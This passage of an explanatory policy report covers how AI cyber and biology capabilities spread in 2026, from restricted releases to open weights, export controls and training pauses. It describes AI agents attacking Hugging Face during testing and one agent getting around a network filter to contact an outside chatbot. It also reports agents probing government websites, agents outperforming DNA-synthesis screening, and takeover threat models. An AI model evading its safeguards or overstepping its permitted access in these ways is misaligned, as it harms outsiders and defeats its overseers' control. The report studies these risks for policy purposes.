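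Far more attacks failed than succeeded. Cloudflare's chief executive said that attempts against PHP had risen from tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes to millions. On 24 October WIRED reported that the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack. The firewall cases became public two days later. When Hacktron wrote its review, Wiz had still seen no complete, successful attack in its own data. Britain also took 32 government services offline as a precaution, mostly while staff installed updates.

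Some incidents grouped under "Black October" had little to do with the arrival of an open model. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?*, for example, includes the compromise of a backup-software supplier, which lasted from April to July. It also cautions that a rising number of reported flaws doesn't mean successful attacks are rising at the same rate. The number goes up when defenders find and report more flaws, even if attackers do nothing new.

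Experts disagree about how long the wave will last. Cloudflare's chief executive expects a prolonged period of intense disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert*. Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy also expects more old flaws to surface but told WIRED that the supply of easy ones is limited. The Firefox experiment suggests one reason both could be right. Defenders can gradually remove a program's old flaws, but new code and newly published fixes will keep giving attackers flaws to exploit.

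### Would an open Mythos in April have been "fine"?

In early October, before the wave of disclosures, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings about Mythos Preview had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the supposedly dangerous level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of harm. He concluded that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought an existing problem would accelerate rather than the risk suddenly changing.

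Lambert was responding to strong predictions. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, because attackers could exploit previously unknown flaws in essentially all software. Anthropic had said its spread could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

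After the October disclosures, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. He thought the Firefox result still showed how many things have to go right for an attacker, who must also get people to visit the prepared page.

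The release of GLM-5.3 is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts. Two months after anyone could download the model, which is roughly equal to Mythos Preview at building exploits, there was no public sign that essential services had collapsed. However, a theft of secrets can stay hidden for months, and criminals need time to build methods around a new tool, just as Epoch AI needed time to build its own.

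The inference from September back to April is weaker, because an April release would have come before most of Project Glasswing's work. By the end of August, partners had been making repairs for almost five months. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws that an attacker with Mythos Preview might have found in April. Lambert would need to show that these repairs made little difference.

Lambert could point to the 75 patches for 530 serious open-source flaws. If most of the old flaws remained in late August, GLM-5.3's users had much the same opportunities as an attacker would have had in April, and the lack of disaster would support him. But this would also mean that Project Glasswing had achieved little in open-source software. If the partners had fixed most of what they found, Anthropic would deserve more credit and Lambert's comparison would be less informative. The published patch figures end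 in May, so they don't show how many flaws remained in late August.

An April release would also have given the model to every defender, including the vast majority left out of Project Glasswing. Lambert thinks open models provide some balance between attack and defence. But access helps only defenders who can fix what they find, and maintainers were already short of time when the reports came from a limited programme. If criminals had also had the model, maintainers would have had no 90-day period to catch up.

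### How good were the forecasts?

Several people had made predictions about how soon other developers would match Mythos Preview and what would follow.

| Forecast | When made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of known but unpatched flaws will probably increase over the next months (Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*) | 28 April | Clear cases in October, but no reliable measure of the rate |
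| Many other companies will have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (Anthropic) | 2 June | An open model came close in under three months |
| A frontier ability becomes open-weight "in a few weeks" (Srinivas Mukkamala of Securin, to SC Media) | July | About 20 weeks from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights |

Chmura's forecast fits what happened to Plex. The company fixed the four flaws in early August, but attackers were still exploiting them in October on servers that people had not updated. Similarly, GitLab fixed an earlier flaw on 12 October, and attackers used it to target the software project Alpine Linux on 20 and 21 October. However, attacks on unpatched software were common long before Mythos Preview.

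The first open model arrived about three months before 2 December, the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast, so a company that planned to be ready by that date would have been late. The forecast was about "many" companies, though, so one early arrival doesn't prove it wrong.

In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber abilities. A lag of that length starting on 7 April would end between early August and early November, and GLM-5.3's weights came out near the start of that period. AISI had warned against using its estimate this way.

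That warning was reasonable, since Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on exploit building. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind the trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. Even with a three-month lead, the low end of Epoch AI's range, they would have caught up no earlier than November 2026. GLM-5.3 was therefore an unusually large advance among open models. Their lag did not grow by nearly as much as Mythos Preview's lead over the trend, perhaps because Zhipu AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks.

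Lawfare argued in July that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model at the level of Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on a desktop computer. GLM-5.3 does not meet that description because, even compressed to four bits per parameter, it needs about 160 gigabytes of memory, five times the capacity of a 32-gigabyte consumer graphics card. But its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and $20.40 in fees.

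## Is society least prepared when a capability appears or when it spreads?

In April 2026 nobody had defended software against a model like Claude Mythos Preview, but only Anthropic and about 50 chosen organisations could use it. By September, defenders had fixed some of the flaws Mythos had found, but anyone with enough hardware could run GLM-5.3, and nobody could recall the copies. Whether society was less prepared in April or in September depends on whether "prepared" means prepared for a single attack or for all the attacks likely to come.

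If N people can use a capability, each makes r attempts a month to misuse it, and a share s of those attempts succeeds, then

successful attacks per month = N × r × s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer restricts a model to 10,000 vetted users, that one user in 100,000 attempts an attack each month, and that 80% of attempts succeed. There will be about one successful attack a year. Two years later, 10 million people can run an equivalent model, and better defences have cut the success rate to 20%. There are now 20 successful attacks a month, 250 times as many as before. Defenders would have had to cut the success rate a thousandfold to keep the number of successful attacks constant.

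Society is therefore probably least prepared for a single attack when a capability first appears. But for any threat that grows with the number of people who can carry it out, expected harm is greater after the capability spreads, unless defences improve extraordinarily fast. The formula, however, counts a stolen password and an epidemic as one attack each, and it leaves out dangers that don't come from malicious users.

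Some places are also less prepared than others. Replying to Kyle Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Qi Haotian argues that the most serious risks tend to arise where connected groups meet fragmented regulation, rather than at the technological frontier. He adds that many developing countries are more exposed to cybercrime and less able to enforce rules, so even a small group could do disproportionate damage there.

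The worst case is a capability that appears and spreads on the same day. *Monday AI Radar 21* quotes an estimate that releasing Mythos Preview's weights immediately would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Lambert thinks the world would have been more or less "fine", but both views are judgements rather than measurements.

### The time between warning and spread

To avoid that worst case, society has to build defences during what Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she points out that many of these defences don't involve AI. Her examples include helping power and water companies rework their security, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, monitoring for new diseases and stockpiling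 protective equipment.

The buffer starts when someone makes a clear forecast, which can happen before any model has the capability. For exploit building, 143 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the likely release of GLM-5.3's weights. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could already occasionally build a Firefox exploit. If someone had discovered this at the time and predicted that models would get better at it, defenders would have had at least six months to prepare.

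For example, when Toner wrote, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun and that work on defences should begin too.

Defenders can easily waste a buffer because they usually need more time than attackers. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. A hospital may have to test an update, find a time to switch off its equipment and train its staff, while a criminal can start using a tool the day they download it. The essay also says that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because they find rules for AI companies easier to justify than changes across society.

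Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Someone could also discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because the models would have spread before they gained the capability.

### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

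Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox or hack the power grid. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but reaching any given level of ability gets cheaper.

Suppose it costs $100 million in computing to give a model some dangerous ability. If better methods cut that cost sixfold a year, it falls to about $2.8 million after two years and $13,000 after five. A government that wants to keep the ability from everyone must at first watch a few companies, and eventually anyone with a good computer. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land are enough to make one.

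Misuse by small groups is mostly a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist who wants help with a known pathogen needs only a model that is good enough. Cyberattacks are a mixed case, since a well-run bank may be using newer models than its attackers. Toner thinks defending with frontier models can work to some extent and should be part of how society uses the buffer.

A policy that is useless for one kind of target can be reasonable for the other. Toner says that export controls on chips can't stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but they may limit how many developers can build the huge computing clusters needed to train frontier models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes measures for both kinds of target, including ways to extend the American lead over China and technologies that help society withstand disruption.

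Loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, is mainly a risk from the most advanced systems. Toner says her argument does not cover it. Societies have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adapting over time would work. The most advanced systems also run first inside the company that built them. If one escaped control there, everyone else would have had no time to adapt.

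People disagree about how likely this is. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He cites the Hugging Face attack as part of his evidence, but notes that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim at a full takeover. Many security practitioners instead blame OpenAI's precautions for the attack. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* falls between these views, arguing that known methods would have prevented the attack but that controlling more capable agents will take considerable investment. Whichever view is right, the danger arose before release.

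Loss of control can also happen more slowly, after a capability has spread. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies handing more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people no longer oversee the important ones. Nobody in this scenario intends harm, and no single model has to be exceptionally capable. Society could adapt, for example by requiring human approval of certain decisions.

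Concentrated power is a frontier problem too, because a company or government gains power over others from an ability they lack. That advantage shrinks when the others catch up. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* gives a small example. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, it had a weaker model answer requests that looked like distillation attempts, without telling the users. After protests, it apologised and made the switch visible. Customers can object to such decisions, but they can't easily go elsewhere while the developer has no equal.

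### Adapting to an attack on a power grid

Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance hinders a dangerous use, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage. The table applies these to one of their examples, an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, with a power grid as the target.

| Link in the chain | What happens | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
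| Use | A terrorist group uses AI to attack the grid operator's network | Avoidance: agreements to prosecute attackers across borders, better detection of intruders |
| Initial harm | The attackers cut off the power | Defence: using AI to find and patch flaws, sharing information about attacks between operators |
| Impact | Hospitals and other services fail, and people die | Remedy: backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, compensation |

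Several mediocre measures can together provide good protection because their effects multiply. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy halves the damage from each success, expected harm falls by seven eighths. The reduction will be smaller if the measures share a weakness, such as a hospital's backup generator depending on the same vulnerable software as the grid.

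Bernardi and colleagues propose a repeating cycle of three steps, because choosing measures once is not enough. People identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, then put the best ones in place and measure how well they work. A grid operator might learn from government tests that a model can take over a simulated network, decide to rehearse a restart, and find in the rehearsal that its engineers can't phone each other without power. The operator would then begin the cycle again with that problem. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to go through this cycle its resilience.

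The cycle can start before anyone suffers harm. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected the spread of AI that finds software flaws. But understanding a risk doesn't guarantee a quick response. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also warn that some damage may be irreversible, which matters most where the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

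### Why biology is slower than software

In computer security, attackers and defenders both work with software. An attacker can copy an exploit for free and use it on thousands of targets within minutes, and a software company can distribute a fix almost as fast, although its customers may not install it. Defenders also learn what is failing from frequent small attacks. Society can therefore learn after a cyber capability has spread, although attacks do damage in the meantime.

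A biological attack requires physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI currently helps people much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. Someone with a design still has to obtain materials, run experiments and work out why they failed. These obstacles remain after a model's weights become public, so biological harm may lag well behind the spread of the model.

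They also give governments a way to intervene without controlling the model. A digital sequence becomes a physical molecule only when someone makes the DNA, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders. Chan and colleagues warn that many checks compare orders with known dangerous sequences, which AI-designed sequences may not resemble. In one set of tests, every AI agent did better than the median human expert at getting round the screening. So this barrier can weaken too, unless screening improves along with the models.

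Few people so far have had both the desire to kill on a large scale and the skill to do it with biological weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains the fear that AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive. In the formula above, r would then rise along with N. Because such attacks are rare, defenders can't count on learning from a series of minor ones.

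The benefit of AI also depends on who uses it. According to Chan and colleagues, lone attackers mainly gain information, while organised groups can combine it with skills and equipment they already have. States gain less relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement in a large weapons programme could matter more than a big improvement for an amateur. Insiders are a separate danger because they can get past the checks that stop outsiders. A state or an insider may have access long before the public does, so the date of an open release is a poor guide to when those threats begin.

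### Can AI help novices in a laboratory?

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned participants to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless.

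Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to support a conclusion. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them a lot.

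The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be, because Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory, participants did not have to acquire the materials, and nobody had to join the tasks into a single project. The trial may also understate what AI can do, because the models are now more than a year old and 40% of the participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

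Researchers disagree about why AI helped so little. One explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing experiments. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another by reading the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, many participants did not use the right materials and method, though they could choose both entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials, but only 29 of them went on to use the right materials and method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, compared with 21% of all 56.

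Wrong advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Sixty people with AI got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, since people who choose well may also be better at laboratory work, and it covers only one of the three core tasks.

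*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this claim some support, since Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but 55% of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Yet more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with the laboratory and materials provided. Inexperience was a substantial barrier in 2025, but it may not remain one.

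Results on written tests are much more alarming. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while leading experts scored 22%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human. The novices apparently used only part of the models' ability, although they may have had older models.

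Later trials have not settled the question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study, published in November, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Nobody did laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. The study also compared two AI models with each other, so it can't show whether either is better than the internet. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models.

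Governments have started to prepare without waiting for that result. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Homeland Security News Wire lists a report in *Science* on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA. If Toner is right that the buffer for biology has already begun, now is the time for this work, because by the time a trial clearly shows a large benefit, the model might already be free to download.

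### Where each threat is most dangerous

The next table lists the main threats by the stage at which each is probably most dangerous. The ratings in the last column are judgements of how well the evidence supports each placement.

| Threat | Most dangerous stage | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals exploiting software flaws | After spread | Many attackers, and many users who update late | Moderate: realistic tests and attacks in October 2026, but AI's part in the attacks is unclear |
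| A small group attacking infrastructure | After spread | The group needs only a fixed level of ability | Weak to moderate: models succeed on simulated networks without human defenders |
| Personalised phishing and impersonation | At release | Ordinary access is enough, and each message can look harmless | Moderate for ability, weak for the amount of harm |
| A novice making a known pathogen | After spread, with a delay | Nobody can withdraw the advice, but laboratory work takes time | Weak: written tests and one small trial with old models |
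| An expert designing a new pathogen | At release of a specialised tool | Such tools are often free to download from the start | Weak: working phages, but no published AI-designed human pathogen |
| Theft or misuse by states and insiders | Inside the developer | They can get access before anyone else has defences | Moderate for weak security, but no known theft of a frontier model |
| AI agents harming outsiders during tests | Inside the developer | Tests give new models tools before anyone knows what they will do | Strong: several confirmed incidents |
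| AI takeover | Inside the developer | The most capable systems run there first | Disputed: arguments and partial precedents |
| Gradual loss of human oversight | After spread | It requires many institutions to rely on AI | Weak: mostly argument |
| Concentrated power | Inside the developer and during restricted access | The advantage shrinks when others catch up | Weak: mostly argument, with a few small examples |

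One model can belong in several rows. Most commentators treated Mythos Preview as a tool that criminals might get hold of, which puts the greatest danger in late August or later, when others could download something similar. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should see it primarily as a warning about loss of control. On that view, the critical period began before the April announcement, while Anthropic was still testing the model. Restricting access gives defenders time to prepare for criminals, but it does nothing about what the model might do inside the company, and it prolongs the period in which only a few organisations have the capability.

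## Can the time before a capability spreads be lengthened, and at what cost?

Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start through Project Glasswing by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Developers can lengthen such a head start by limiting who can use a model, publishing its weights later, protecting the weights from theft, preventing competitors from training on its outputs, or training its successor more slowly. Governments can lengthen it by restricting chip sales. Most of these measures become much less effective once one capable developer declines to take part.

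### GPT-2's staged release in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

Others tried to replicate the full model before OpenAI released it. In June a student, Connor Leahy, said he had trained a copy, but he decided not to publish it, and it turned out to be much weaker than the original. The first public replication at full size came on 22 August from Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, who estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Staged release therefore kept a model of this size from the public for 189 days. OpenAI withheld its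 own model for another 75 days, although people could already get one that size elsewhere.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or the model may never have been very dangerous. During the delay, most outside researchers could not examine the full model, for example to learn how to recognise its writing. OpenAI eased this problem by sharing the model with a few research institutions, an early form of vetted access.

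The case for waiting is stronger when a model might cause serious harm, because the developer can't withhold it once it is published. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the Chinese developer for releasing its open-weight model V3.2 in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests in its documentation. It compared this with the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was later found to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model's hosts eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

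Zhipu AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Serious flaws took about that long to patch on average in Anthropic's open-source work, so the delay helped only defenders who heard about a flaw at once and could fix it quickly. A longer delay would have helped more defenders, unless another developer had published an equally capable model first.

### Access for vetted users

OpenAI launched Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, on 11 May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Since August it has had two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to be tested. The Next Web reports that access depends on identity checks, account security, monitoring and limits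 on permitted uses.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's own figures for how often each version completed sensitive requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
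| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* explains that OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the difference between 1.5% and 95% therefore probably comes from what the models refuse to do, although the extra training also improved the cyber model's skills. A criminal who gets past the public model's refusals may gain much of the ability OpenAI reserves for approved users.

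How long such restrictions delay someone depends on whether they can defeat a model's safeguards. By 11 May OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, and IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that the model scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Someone who could defeat those safeguards had to wait about five weeks for comparable skill on these tasks, while someone who couldn't had to wait up to 143 days, until Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3's weights.

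Giving more defenders access also gives attackers more ways to get it. If each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting a criminal use its account, the annual chance of at least one such case is 5% with 50 organisations and 86% with 2,000. Losing control of an account is less serious than losing the weights, since the developer can close the account once it notices.

OpenAI limits this risk by giving its strongest models to fewer people first. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer. By then, some customers had been able to use the older model for 87 days.

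### Who goes without

Restrictions meant for attackers also hinder defenders. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says Hugging Face staff could not use frontier models while responding to the July attack by OpenAI's agents. He thinks Daybreak Blue solves that problem. Yet some researchers say its remaining limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The 2.0% completion rate partly supports their complaint, although many defensive jobs don't require an attack.

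In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Anthropic had estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, so Daybreak had reached at most about 1% of them. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It gives priority to defenders with small budgets, such as water companies, local governments and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

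Other organisations can benefit through their security suppliers. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) names sixteen companies, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, that may use OpenAI's cyber models on their clients' systems. The clients receive the findings but not the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) argues that these partners already know their customers' systems and can tell which flaws matter. For a small hospital, an expert with the model may well be more useful than the model alone.

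The arrangement also gives a few companies considerable power. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were partners in Project Glasswing and, at its launch, Daybreak, so they had early access to the best models from two developers. A smaller security firm without access must compete against them with weaker tools, and its customers have a reason to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the models, also decide who counts as a trusted defender.

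### Chips, distillation and stolen weights

Export controls are meant to delay competitors by limiting the advanced chips they can buy. The likely delay follows from how fast training gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor g every year, and a control multiplies a follower's cost by k, a follower with a constant budget arrives later by

delay = ln k / ln g years

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Schneider in early 2025 that costs were falling roughly fourfold a year (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). The table also uses a factor of 16, one of the higher estimates of followers' yearly savings.

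| Effect on the follower's cost | Delay if costs fall 4-fold a year | Delay if costs fall 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6 months | 3 months |
| Triples | 10 months | 5 months |
| Rises tenfold | 20 months | 10 months |

A one-time increase in cost therefore delays each capability by a fixed amount. The delay would keep growing only if the controls also kept the follower's chip supply growing more slowly than the leader's.

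Nobody seems to have measured how much time the controls have added. Tom's Hardware reported that tighter rules on renting chips and new obstacles to distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. If they would otherwise have stayed six months behind, the two measures would add at most three months, about as much as doubling a follower's costs at the faster rate.

Better methods, smuggling and chips rented abroad can all weaken the controls. The controls also do less to stop developers that can improve an old model instead of training a new one. Zhipu AI said that GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its advance in building exploits came from post-training. Post-training usually takes far fewer chips than training a new base model. Once a model's weights are public, a user needs only enough chips to run it.

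Developers limit distillation by identifying and blocking customers who collect a model's answers to train their own models. Epoch AI estimates that distillation may cut the computing a follower needs several-fold. If the cut is threefold, stopping distillation completely would delay followers by five to ten months, according to the table. The longer delay is more realistic because the 16-fold rate behind the shorter one already includes gains from distillation.

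Developers are unlikely to prevent distillation completely, because useful distillation takes relatively little text and a competitor can spread its requests over many accounts. CNA reports that OpenAI said in November it was seeing more attempts to distil its models. Competitors can also distil from any strong open-weight model without asking permission. Stricter detection also affects honest customers, as Anthropic found when it had a weaker model answer some Claude Fable 5 users without telling them.

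Protecting a model's weights prevents theft from ending the delay early, but even perfect security cannot extend the delay beyond the time a competitor needs to build its own model. There is no known theft of a frontier model, so there is no record of how much time security has added. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has now set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues.

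### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026 after discovering problems with its models. In August, soon after the Hugging Face attack, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra could build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the training pauses that followed. In September the company stopped more of its work. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed American government websites during the summer.

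Anthropic's delay was precautionary. Amodei wrote in an essay published on 30 November that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | From about 25 September, with no fixed end |
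| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it to help develop a more capable one. The company's smaller research projects continue.

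Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* cites METR's finding that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original start date and only it will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had already told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

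Neither company stopped releasing models for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber 41 days after announcing its September pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay.

### Does a leader's pause give defenders more time?

A pause can delay the first appearance of a capability, its spread, or both. Suppose that, without a pause, a leader would reach a dangerous capability in month 10 and another developer would publish an equally capable open-weight model in month 15, giving defenders five months. The next table shows what happens if the leader starts training two months late, or if it trains on time, tells defenders what the model can do, and waits two more months to release it.

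| What the leader does | If followers work independently | If followers depend entirely on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Starts training two months late | Appears in month 12, spreads in month 15: 3 months | Appears in month 12, spreads in month 17: 5 months |
| Withholds the finished model for two more months | Appears in month 10, spreads in month 15: 5 months | Appears in month 10, spreads in month 17: 7 months |

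In this example, delaying training never lengthens the interval, and shortens it if followers continue at their own pace. Withholding a finished model can lengthen the interval because defenders get their warning on time while followers have to wait for the model they want to imitate. Delaying training can still help defenders who are already working because of an earlier forecast, since the time they have depends on when the capability spreads.

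Real followers fall between the two columns because they imitate the leaders but also make their own improvements. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic benefits from appearing to make such sacrifices, but the claim fits OpenAI's rapid progress that spring. It suggests that a leader that pauses loses much of its lead over the other, and that the pause delays the frontier by less than the length of the pause.

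Delaying the frontier by six weeks would require the other leading companies to slow down too. Amodei has asked for this, and in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for his proposal, but the two most important governments did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's president called it a "Cold War playbook".

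Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether. In KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he calls this "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this objection applies only to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part.

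The pauses of 2026 still had a purpose. OpenAI needed to get its agents under control, and Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. A pause that prevents a theft or an escape during testing may do far more for society than delaying an ordinary release by six weeks. In that case, the benefit comes from what the company does during the pause, and a faster competitor with poor security could still cause the same harm.

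### Preventing spread or preparing for it

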